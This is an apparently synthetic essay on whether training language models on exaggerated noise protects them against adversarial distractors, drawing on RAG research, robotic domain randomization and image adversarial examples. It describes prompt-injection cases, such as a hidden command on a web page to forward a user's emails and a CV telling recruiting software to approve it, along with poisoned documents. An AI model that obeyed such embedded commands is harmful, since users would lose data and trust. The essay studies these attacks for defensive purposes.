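# Does training language models on exaggerated noise make them resist adversarial distractors?

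## Noise, distractors and adversaries

Large language models often work from text that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails, company files and the output of other programs. Much of this text consists of distractors, which do not help with the task and may mislead the model. One proposed remedy is to train the model on exaggerated noise, meaning disturbances larger, more frequent or harder than those its developers expect in use, in the hope that it will then ignore milder noise. Domain randomization, a related method in robotics, trains a robot in simulators whose properties vary at random. Researchers disagree about how far the idea carries over to language models, and especially about whether it prepares them for text written to make them fail.

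### One question, four documents

*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "How much money did the film 'Titanic' make?" In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them. If the input includes the right page, the model can read off a worldwide total of $2.187 billion. Now suppose the question is asked four times, each time with one extra document beside the right page.

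A random distractor is extra text on another subject, included without regard to the question. A definition of a ship as a large vessel that carries cargo or passengers is a near example, though it is not entirely random, since the word "Titanic" probably has something to do with its presence. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses more random distractors, either documents drawn at random from an unrelated collection or someone's unrelated chat history.

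The next sentence is about the film *Interstellar*, which took $675 million worldwide. This is the right kind of fact, but about the wrong film. It is a hard distractor, meaning text that resembles useful evidence but does not support the answer. Researchers mostly call this a "hard negative", which *The Distracting Effect* (2025), a paper on irrelevant passages in RAG, defines as a passage that is irrelevant to the question but seems relevant to the search system. The term comes from the training of search systems, where developers use such passages as counter-examples. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how well models understand documents, instead uses them to check whether a model can still find the one relevant document among many plausible ones.

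On the third try, the extra document is about the right film but gives a false total of $5.187 billion. A careful reader could catch the error, because the regional figures in Fang and colleagues' invented passage add up to only $3.187 billion. Such an error can be an honest mistake in a database. But if somebody wrote the passage to make the model repeat the false figure, it is an adversarial distractor. The wording can be identical in both cases, but an author who wants the model to fail can look at the result and try again with other words.

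An attacker also has to get the text in front of the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) distinguishes rewriting passages after the search has picked them, for instance in a compromised cache, from planting a new document, called a poisoned document, in the collection for the search to pick. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), a poisoned document works only if the search retrieves it and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. The chance of success is the product of the two probabilities.

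Finally, a page might have entirely correct box-office figures but also contain a command, in white text on a white background, for the model to forward the user's emails to a stranger. A command hidden in data the model reads is an injected instruction, and the attack is called prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. A model could report $2.187 billion correctly and also send the emails, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would miss the attack.

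### How the search chooses, and why near misses matter

Fasolino describes a typical small RAG system. It converts the question and every stored passage into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then copies the three passages closest to the question into the model's input, with an instruction to answer only from them or say that there is not enough information. The comparison measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true. A good search system will therefore seldom deliver the ship passage, but it may well deliver *Interstellar*, and nothing in the comparison favors the true *Titanic* total over the false one.

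Something similar happens inside the model, which processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A mechanism called attention scores each token of the input for its relevance to what the model is working on, then uses an exponential function to convert the scores into shares that add up to one. Mohsin and colleagues show that for one useful token to keep a fixed share among *N* tokens, its lead in score has to grow roughly as the logarithm of *N*. If the other 999 of 1,000 tokens are equally irrelevant, the useful one needs a lead of about 6.9 to hold half the attention. Among 10,000 tokens, it needs about 9.2.

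The same arithmetic shows the effect of a look-alike. If we add to those 1,000 tokens one that scores as high as the useful token, the useful token's share drops from a half to a third. It would take 999 more irrelevant tokens to cause the same drop. Real models combine many such mechanisms in many layers, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show why the amount of noise and its difficulty are separate quantities.

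### More, harder, more varied

"Exaggerated" can mean several things, and papers do not always specify which. A developer can use more noise, by putting ten useless documents beside the right one when users will meet two, or by adding distractors to most training examples instead of a few. The developer can also make the noise harder, by replacing passages about ships with passages about *Interstellar*, and those with passages that give false totals for *Titanic*. In image research, the strength of a disturbance has a natural measure, the size of the change to each pixel. Text has no such measure, so strength has to mean something like how close the noise is to real evidence or, for an injected instruction, how plausibly the command passes for part of the task.

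Variety is a separate matter, and it is easy to overestimate. NoisyInstruct, the training set that Lee and colleagues built, is varied in that it contains random documents, random chats, hard distractors and examples with no distractor, but a large collection of attacks may be much less varied than its size suggests. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes automated attack tools that find a trick that works, such as telling the model that the user's task is already finished, and then reuse it on task after task. The tools include checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording. A tool can pass them by changing capital letters, so ten thousand texts produced this way might contain only a handful of techniques.

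### Average loss and worst loss

Most of the disagreement comes from two training objectives. Let *x* be a question with its clean documents, *y* the right answer, and *θ* the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let *g* be a disturbance, a function that alters the clean input, for example by inserting the *Interstellar* sentence. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022), a theoretical paper, defines disturbances this way, which suits text better than the added noise used in most image research. The loss *L* is a number that is large when the model's answer is bad.

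The average-case objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim r}\; L(\theta, g(x), y)$$

In words: find the parameters that make the loss smallest on average, over questions and over disturbances drawn at random from a fixed distribution *r*. The worst-case objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{g \in G}\; L(\theta, g(x), y)$$

Adversarial training pairs each question with the most harmful disturbance in an allowed set *G*, or the most harmful one a search can find, and minimizes the resulting loss. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets out both this worst-case objective and the averaging objective for image classifiers, and traces the averaging approach back to 1992.

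A model can do very well on average and very badly in the worst case. Suppose the allowed set holds 1,000 documents, and the model answers correctly beside 999 of them but always answers wrongly beside the remaining one. With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is 0.001 and the worst-case loss is 1. Training on randomly drawn documents does little to fix this, because the harmful document comes up in one draw out of a thousand and contributes a thousandth of the training signal. Robey and colleagues cite evidence that real adversarial inputs are similarly concentrated in small regions of the input space.

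If there were only 1,000 possible documents, enough random draws would cover them all. The set of all possible pages of text is far too big to cover, so training on noise has to rely on generalization, meaning that resistance to the disturbances in the training set has to carry over to ones that weren't in it. Making the noise harder or more varied changes *r*, which helps only to the extent that it makes the texts that do harm more likely to be drawn, or teaches a habit that also works on them.

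The worst case also has a weakness, because it covers only what somebody has put into *G*. Fang and colleagues train against the worst of four conditions: the right document alone, or the right document with an off-topic passage, a near miss or a false answer. They don't include hidden commands, so success on that objective would not show how a model handles the fourth document in the *Titanic* example. The maximum is also hard to find, even for images, as Robey and colleagues point out. They propose a compromise that tolerates failure on a small fraction of disturbances. With the tolerance at 1%, the model that fails beside one document in 1,000 would pass, even though an attacker who knew which document it was could make the model fail every time.

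### What repeated tries do

An attacker who does not know can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000 and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.632$$

or about 63%. After 100 tries it is 9.5%, and after 3,000 it is 95%. Suppose better training cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. A thousand tries now succeed with a probability of only 9.5%, but 10,000 tries bring it back to 63%. The training has made the attack ten times as expensive, which may be worth a lot or very little depending on what a try costs.

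In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the probability that at least one try succeeds as 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability that try *i* succeeds. They apply this formula to ordinary use as well as to attacks. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can usually be harmless but occasionally go wrong. A deployed model may receive billions of inputs a day, and at that scale some failures can become likely without an adversary, even if each input has a low probability of causing one.

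The formula's doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. Someone who submits a thousand rewordings of one failed trick will do worse than the formula suggests. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, should do better, because they can learn from each failure what to try next.

### Three views

Engineers who train robots in randomized simulators tend to believe that exaggerated noise works because a system that has coped with worse conditions than it will meet in use has learned to pick out what matters. Lee and colleagues apply much of this thinking to language models, though they combine varied distractors with a reward for identifying the helpful text. If the reasoning holds for language models, a model trained on enough hard and varied distractors will also resist false documents and hidden commands of kinds it never saw in training, and its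 failure rate will stay low even when someone searches for failures.

Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong, mostly doubt that random noise can prepare a model for an opponent who chooses the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that image classifiers can be relatively robust to random noise and still vulnerable to worst-case changes. If language models behave the same way, noise training should help with the ship passage and perhaps with *Interstellar*, but much less with a false total or a hidden command whose author can revise it. Training against attacks found by search should then work better than training on any amount of random text.

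Security engineers tend to think that no training is enough without safeguards outside the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. If he is right, even a model trained against strong attacks will sometimes fail, and a persistent attacker will find a way to make it fail. Some researchers look for certificates, which are proofs that an output cannot change under any disturbance within a stated limit. David C instead recommends using fixed rules to restrict what the system can do, so that a model reading a stranger's web page has no access to the user's email.

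## The case for exaggerated noise

The best argument for exaggerated noise comes from robotics, where it dates to the 1990s. Some researchers evolved robot controllers instead of designing them. A program created a population of small neural networks, scored each one on a task, then recombined and mutated the high scorers to make the next generation. This takes hundreds of thousands of tests, which are slow to run on real robots. Evolving a controller that could drive one small wheeled robot around without hitting anything took 65 hours. Simulators run much faster, but a controller that does well in simulation may fail on the real machine, a problem that roboticists call the reality gap.

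Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator could be crude and incomplete as long as its designer randomized it in the right way, and that any controller that consistently scored well across trials would then work on the real robot. The usual advice had been to build a careful simulator, check it against the real robot and add the right amount of noise.

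### What a simulator models and what it makes up

The base set consists of the real interactions that the designer chooses to model, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall or how the wheels respond to a motor signal. The robot must be able to do its task relying on them alone. But a simulator also needs values for many things that the designer has not measured or does not care about. Jakobi calls these made-up parts the implementation aspects.

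The made-up parts of a simulation can be hard to spot. Suppose the designer knows that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns something between 0 and 13, but doesn't know how the readings are distributed within that range. The program has to return some number, so a programmer might simply have it return 7 every time. The range belongs to the base set, but the 7 is made up. A controller could evolve to depend on the 7, and would then fail on a real robot whose sensor returned 4.

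The remedy is to draw new values for every made-up part before each trial and score each controller on its average over several trials. A controller that exploits a made-up detail does well only when the detail happens to suit it, so its average falls and it leaves fewer descendants. To score well every time, a controller must in practice use the base set, which stays the same from trial to trial. The designer can vary the made-up parts as much as they like, since the robot needs nothing from them.

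The designer must vary the base set less, because the robot depends on it. No model of a sensor or a wheel is exact, so the designer also changes these parts slightly between trials, by roughly as much as the model might be wrong. Controllers that survive can cope with many slightly different sensors and wheels, so they should also cope with the real ones. If the designer varies the base set too much, no reliable controller evolves.

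The noise also has to vary between trials, in both amount and character. If a simulator adds the same heavy noise during every trial, controllers can evolve to rely on it as a regular feature of the simulated world, as Jakobi and two colleagues found in 1995.

### Two robots

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. This required it to remember which side the lamp was on after it could no longer detect the light.

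The simulator modeled only an endless straight corridor, with no T-junction. When the simulated robot had gone far enough, the program turned it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. The corridor's width also varied from trial to trial, between 13 and 23 cm, as did its length, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. Among the modeled parts, the wheel speeds got a random offset of up to 1 cm per second, and the sensors' response curve shifted slightly.

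Each controller's score was its average over ten trials, with a bonus of 100 points for a correct turn. A controller that always turned left would earn the bonus about half the time, but would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of earning it in all ten trials. Reliable controllers appeared after about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one onto the Khepera and ran it 60 times in corridors of three widths. It turned correctly every time, even in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training.

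The second robot was a camera that hung from a gantry and moved around a black-walled arena. It had to head for a white triangle rather than a white square. Other researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the real machine. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under lamps that flashed at different rates.

Jakobi did not simulate the lamps. The simulator relied instead on the fact that, under almost any lighting, a pixel pointed at black wall reads between 0 and 13 and a pixel pointed at a white shape reads 14 or 15. Within those ranges, the readings might flicker over time in one trial, change as the robot turned in another, and stay constant in a third. Pixels pointed at the floor or ceiling could read anything, so the controller could not rely on them. To account for the machine's warped mirror and sticky rails, the simulator also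 varied the viewing angles, the corners of the shapes and the robot's momentum. Under the flashing lamps, the controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 runs with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Jakobi was blocking the light during one of the five failures.

These results are striking, though each comes from a single evolved controller on a simple task. Besides adding noise, Jakobi had to know which facts about the world were both dependable and sufficient for the task. The gantry experiment also required a better kind of network, because the design that had worked on the real machine never produced a reliable controller in repeated runs in the randomized simulator.

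### Random textures

Domain randomization revived the idea for deep learning about twenty years later. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace the method to Jakobi, contrary to the common belief that it began with deep learning. They define the training goal as the expected reward over a distribution of simulator settings, which is the average-case objective with physics in place of text.

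Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained it only on simulated images, which they did not try to make realistic. Every surface got a random color, a gradient between two random colors or a random checker pattern. They also varied the number and position of the lights and placed up to ten other geometric shapes on the table as distractors. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the network would handle real images as one more variation.

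They then tested the network on 480 webcam images of real objects. Its average error in locating them was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot that used two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, in increasingly cluttered scenes. In another test, the robot picked up a can of Spam from among other groceries in 9 of 10 attempts, although only geometric shapes had surrounded the can during training.

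Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time. The results give the average error on real images, in centimeters:

| Training | Object alone | With distractor objects | Partly hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise added to the images | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractor objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

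Removing distractor objects from training only slightly worsened the network's ability to find an object on an empty table, but it quadrupled the error on a cluttered one. Random textures and lighting had not taught the network to ignore clutter, and adding random noise to the images made almost no difference. The network improved when it trained on the kind of disturbance it would later meet, which is the paper's most useful result for anyone applying the method to text.

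Realism mattered much less. In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017) trained a system to grasp objects using millions of shapes a program had assembled from random parts. Few of the shapes looked like everyday objects, but the system succeeded in 80% of its attempts to grasp real ones. In simulation, it did about as well as a system trained on realistic objects.

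Some kinds of unrealistic variation may not help. Muratore and colleagues point out that impossible color patterns have made object detectors more robust, but that no research suggests any benefit from impossible physics, such as objects with negative mass. Jakobi's distinction explains the difference. The color of a table doesn't affect where an object is, so a simulator can scramble the color freely, but a robot that pushes the object depends on the object's mass.

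### A theorem about the gap

Experiments like these do not explain why a policy (the rule by which a robot chooses its actions) should do well in a world it has never seen, just because it did well on average in others. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that it will, under certain assumptions. They imagine a set of *M* simulators that differ in their physics, for example in how slippery the floor is. One of them, *u\**, matches the real world, but nobody knows which. In each training episode, the program picks a simulator at random and the robot acts in it for *H* steps. Training returns the policy π with the highest average reward across the set. The gap is the reward that this policy loses in the real world, compared with the best policy for that world:

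$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{u^*} - V^{\pi}_{u^*}$$

Here *V* is the expected total reward over the *H* steps. Each step pays at most 1, so the gap can never exceed *H*. The main result for a finite set of simulators is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where *D* limits how many steps the robot needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the length of the task. A task that is 100 times as long costs about ten times as much in total, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth.

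One step of the proof shows how training on an average can protect against the worst case. Suppose some policy loses at most *C* in each of the *M* simulators, so its losses add up to at most *MC*. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its losses also add up to at most *MC*. Since no loss is negative, the trained policy loses at most *MC* in any single simulator, including whichever one turns out to be real. This guarantee gets weaker as the number of simulators grows.

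It remains to show that some policy has small losses in every simulator, and this can require memory. Suppose there are two simulators, each with two levers. In the first, the left lever gives a reward of 1 per pull and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. A policy without memory can't use the results of earlier pulls, so it pulls the left lever with some fixed probability *p*. Over *H* pulls, it loses an average of (1 − *p*)*H* in the first simulator and *pH* in the second, so it must lose at least *H*/2 in one of them. A policy with memory can pull the left lever once and switch if it gets nothing, which loses at most 1 however long the task lasts. So a policy with memory that is trained on varied simulators can do more than ignore the variation, because it can work out which simulator it is in and adapt.

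The theorem assumes that the real world is in the set of simulators. When the set is infinite, as it is when friction can take any value in a range, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to the real one. The robot must also be able to recover from its mistakes, which is why the theorem includes *D*. If the robot can fall down a staircase in an early experiment and never get back up, the gap can be proportional to *H*, which makes the guarantee worthless. Finally, Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average, which no real training run is guaranteed to do.

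The bound is also weaker than the formula suggests. If we set the unstated constant to 1 and take ten simulators and a *D* of ten steps, the bound falls below *H* only for tasks longer than about 1.7 million steps. A robot that acts 40 times a second would need more than eleven hours to take that many steps. Real policies may do much better than the bound, but the theorem would not explain their success. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticizes how quickly the bound grows with the number of simulators, and attributes this partly to uniform randomization ignoring any data already available from the real robot. A paper on balancing a pole, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), adds that all known bounds of this type require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas most robots can vary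 their movements continuously.

### Legged robots and the limits of randomization

A controller that works in simulation can fail on a real walking robot if the simulator leaves out something important. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot, to trot and gallop. Their early simulations treated its motors as ideal, with torque proportional to current. In real motors the torque levels off at high currents, and the real robot often sank down or failed to lift its feet under a controller that worked well in simulation. The early simulations also left out the delay in the real robot's sensor readings, which can make a controller oscillate and fail.

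Randomizing the strength of an ideal motor cannot reproduce the way a real motor's output levels off. Tan and colleagues measured the real motors and the delay, built both into the simulator, and used randomization to cover the remaining errors.

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, concluded that randomizing a walking robot's simulated physics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. They trained controllers for a four-legged robot, Laikago, without randomization, and the controllers worked on the real robot. In simulation these controllers tolerated a delay of about 17 milliseconds, while the real delay was usually under 4, so there was little left for randomization to fix. When they withheld the robot's estimate of its own velocity, or made its motors too stiff, randomization alone was not enough to make the controllers work on the real robot.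 Randomization did help when it covered the things that caused real trouble, but randomizing things that did not matter made the robot more cautious and hardly more robust.

More computing power has not removed this limit. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a team that trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in 4,096 simulations at once, randomizing friction, mass and starting positions. Transfer to the real robot was still difficult until the team added a neural network that modeled the motors.

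Even so, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, lists training on widely varied simulations among the most common ways to deal with the reality gap. Some newer versions adjust the amount of variation during training. Automatic domain randomization, for example, widens the ranges as the robot improves. In the most recent overview, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (November 2026), He and Xu review 232 works and conclude that randomization builds tolerance to whatever the simulator varies, at the risk of making the robot too cautious. When a simulator but little real data is available, they suggest modeling the physics that engineers can measure, randomizing the rest, and letting the policy adapt from its recent history. This is close to what Jakobi proposed, except that the policy also has memory.

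He and Xu are least optimistic about soft materials. In one study that randomized both appearance and physics, a robot succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% of the time at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. Of the remedies they compare for cloth, randomizing harder narrowed the gap between simulation and reality the least, though they consider the studies too inconsistent to rank. They also graded 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality. For 34 of them, the experiment isolated the method that was supposed to help, but only three of those also reported how much results varied between runs. They found no independent replication of any claim. The evidence that randomization can work is therefore much better than the evidence about how much it helps.

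### From robots to text

In theory, the argument carries over easily to language models. In the *Titanic* example, the base set is the page with the film's true total, along with the ability to read a figure off such a page. The implementation aspects are everything else in the input, including the number, topics, order and style of the other documents, none of which changes what the film earned. A developer following Jakobi would vary the surrounding text wildly between training examples and the evidence only modestly, for instance by rewording it or moving it around. A model that answered correctly across all these examples would have to rely on the evidence, because nothing else in the input would predict the answer.

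Jakobi's warning about dependable noise applies here too. Suppose every training example contains one useful page from a news site and four useless ones from an encyclopedia. A model could get a perfect score by relying on whichever page reads like news, but that rule would fail when all five pages came from news sites. A varied mixture like Lee and colleagues' NoisyInstruct makes such shortcuts harder to learn.

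The value of memory carries over less closely to language models. A language model reads its whole input before it answers, so it can compare documents and notice, for example, that a page's regional figures do not add up to its total. But it usually can't try an answer and see what happens, as the policy with the levers can. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a single answer, because at *H* = 1 its bound exceeds the worst possible loss. It might be more useful for an AI agent that takes many steps and can check its sources along the way.

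For the argument to hold for text, three conditions have to be met:

- **The disturbance leaves the right answer unchanged.** A simulator knows where an object is, however much clutter it adds. Text offers no such assurance. If cinemas show *Titanic* again and a newer page gives a higher total, that page is evidence, and a developer who labels it as noise will train the model to be wrong. The closer a distractor comes to looking like evidence, the more careful the developer has to be.
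- **The training range covers what the model will meet.** Some tolerance does extend beyond the range, as the narrow corridor and the can of Spam show. But in both cases the new disturbance was of a familiar kind. Varied textures did not prepare Tobin and colleagues' network for clutter, so there is no reason to assume that practice with off-topic passages will prepare a language model for hidden commands.
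- **The model can tell evidence from filler.** The gantry robot could do this because black walls never read above 13 and white shapes never read below 14. If the two ranges had been identical, no amount of training would have helped. A language model is in that position when two pages give different totals and nothing in the pages, or in what it already knows, favors either one.

An opponent breaks the coverage condition. A floor's friction doesn't change in response to a robot's training, so an engineer can estimate its likely range and train on a wider one. Someone writing text to make a model fail can wait until training is over, then look for cases it left out or rare ones it barely covered. The theorem's guarantee would still hold if the opponent had to choose one of the *M* worlds in the training set and keep it for the whole task. For text, though, *M* would have to be the number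 of all possible pages, and the bound would be useless.

The opponent may also make a distractor hard to tell from evidence by copying the form of a genuine page and changing only the total. But a crude trick can also work if the training data contained nothing like it.

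## The case that random noise cannot stand in for an adversary

The advantage an adversary gains by choosing a disturbance instead of drawing it at random is clearest in image recognition. An image is a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, and the size of a change is the length of the vector added to that list. For the simplest classifiers, we can calculate the adversary's advantage exactly.

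### The geometry of a flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value in an image by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the total is above a threshold. The images that land exactly on the threshold form a flat boundary through the space of all possible images. Suppose a correctly labeled image lies at a distance *r* from this boundary. An opponent who knows the weights can change the label by moving the image straight toward the boundary by slightly more than *r*.

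Random noise is far less efficient. Gaussian noise adds a separate random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary can change the label. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image contains. The noise causes an error when this part exceeds *r*, so

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

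where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*.

The total length of the noise does depend on the number of values, *n*, and is about σ√*n*. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 388σ. If the noise causes an error 1% of the time, *r* is about 2.33σ. The adversary therefore needs a disturbance only about 1/167 as long as the noise, because almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect the label.

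Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the formula describes them surprisingly well. In one example, they added noise of length about 31 to a photograph of a panda, and the network answered "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts that a chosen disturbance of length 0.246 could produce the same mistake. A search found one of length 0.189, about 1/166 as long as the noise. When any wrong label counted, the search found one of length 0.024.

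### The square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers can tolerate random noise larger than the worst-case disturbance they can tolerate by a factor proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. A random perturbation spreads its length over all *d* dimensions, so only about 1/√*d* of it points toward the decision boundary.

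They illustrate the weakness with a toy task. Each image contains one line, and the classifier has to decide whether the line is vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also very slightly brighter in the vertical images and very slightly darker in the horizontal ones, a difference people would hardly notice. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness, without detecting the direction of the line.

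Suppose the images are 25 by 25 pixels, the line has a brightness of about 1, and the shift in brightness is 0.01. Darkening every pixel of a vertical image by slightly more than 0.01 always changes the label. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as strong at each pixel, changes it only about 0.6% of the time, because the bright and dark errors mostly cancel. A developer who tested this classifier with heavy noise would conclude that it was robust, although it relies entirely on the wrong feature.

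In their 2016 paper, Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries, provided that the boundary bends only gently near the image. The condition gets stricter as *d* grows. They also considered semi-random noise, in which the opponent chooses the worst disturbance within *m* randomly picked directions. The opponent then needs a disturbance about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the shortest one that works. With 150,528 values, a purely random direction typically needs about 388 times the minimum length. An opponent who can use 1% of the directions needs only about ten times the minimum, so even slight control over the disturbance removes most of the protection that randomness gives.

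### What the formula concedes

The same formula also supports training on exaggerated noise. If we write μ for the error rate under noise, it becomes

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

so a classifier that keeps the same error rate when the noise doubles must also have doubled its distance from the boundary. An opponent then needs a disturbance twice as long. In this sense, noise training does protect against an adversary, though it leaves the ratio of 167 unchanged.

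The difficulty is keeping the error rate the same. Ford and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested each network on the amount of noise it had trained with. The network trained with σ at 0.075 got 9.6% of new images wrong. The one trained with σ at 0.15 got 22.5% wrong, even though it had learned its noisy training images almost perfectly.

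Reducing errors at a fixed amount of noise gains even less. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises *r* from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Ford and colleagues calculate that with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 units away. A change of that length can be almost invisible on the large photographs they used.

A more complicated boundary does not help. Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If noise causes errors 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error, and no boundary shape keeps errors farther away than a flat one. The theorem concerns images that already contain noise, so it does not directly limit how far a clean image can be from an error. But rare failures under heavy noise are still evidence of nearby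 failures that an opponent could find. Randomized smoothing, a defense that provides certificates, uses closely related geometry.

### Noise training against chosen disturbances

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared the two kinds of training directly. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a fast attack that needs only one step. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to increase the loss, and then changes every pixel by the same small amount in its own harmful direction. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they allowed a change of 0.25. The networks made these errors on the altered digits:

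| Training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25 | 86.2% |
| Each pixel changed by a random amount up to 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% |

The random changes in the second row altered each pixel by as much as the attack did, yet training on them hardly helped. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such noise has no effect, on average, in any particular direction, so it often doesn't make the training example harder. For example, suppose a linear model has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a digit) and weights of equal size, so that each pixel's change moves the output up or down by one unit. If every change moves the output the same way, the total is 784 units. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, typically leaving about 28 units.

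Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) argued in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* that noise has an advantage over adversarial training, because adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions, usually one per training image, while Gaussian noise covers many. They combined noise training with a cap on the signals inside the network and reported that this worked better than the leading defenses.

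Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defense and beat it every time with an existing attack. Noise training alone raised the average length of the disturbance needed to fool the model from 2.04 to 2.66 on MNIST, and from 0.56 to 0.66 on CIFAR-10. The training noise was exaggerated, since its typical length, calculated from its strength at each pixel, works out to about 8.4 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10, three to four times as long as the disturbances that still defeated the model. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases the required length by much more.

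Ford and colleagues found a less one-sided pattern. Noise training moderately improved resistance to chosen disturbances, and adversarial training improved resistance to noise. Each did best on its own kind of disturbance. They also tested the models on common corruptions, such as blur, fog and graininess, which happen to images without an opponent. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Average over corruptions | Grainy "shot" noise | Severe fog | Severe loss of contrast |
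|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Gaussian noise (up to σ = 0.1) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 44.2% | 55.3% |

Both methods helped on average but seriously hurt performance on fog and contrast. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that noise training had made one kind of disturbance far more damaging.

### Average and worst case on the same images

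*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) explains that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training differ partly because they optimize different things. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise of a given strength has almost the same length, so training on it minimizes the average loss over the surface of a sphere around each image. This objective does not control the loss inside the sphere, where the shorter disturbances are. Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst point it can find anywhere in a ball around each image.

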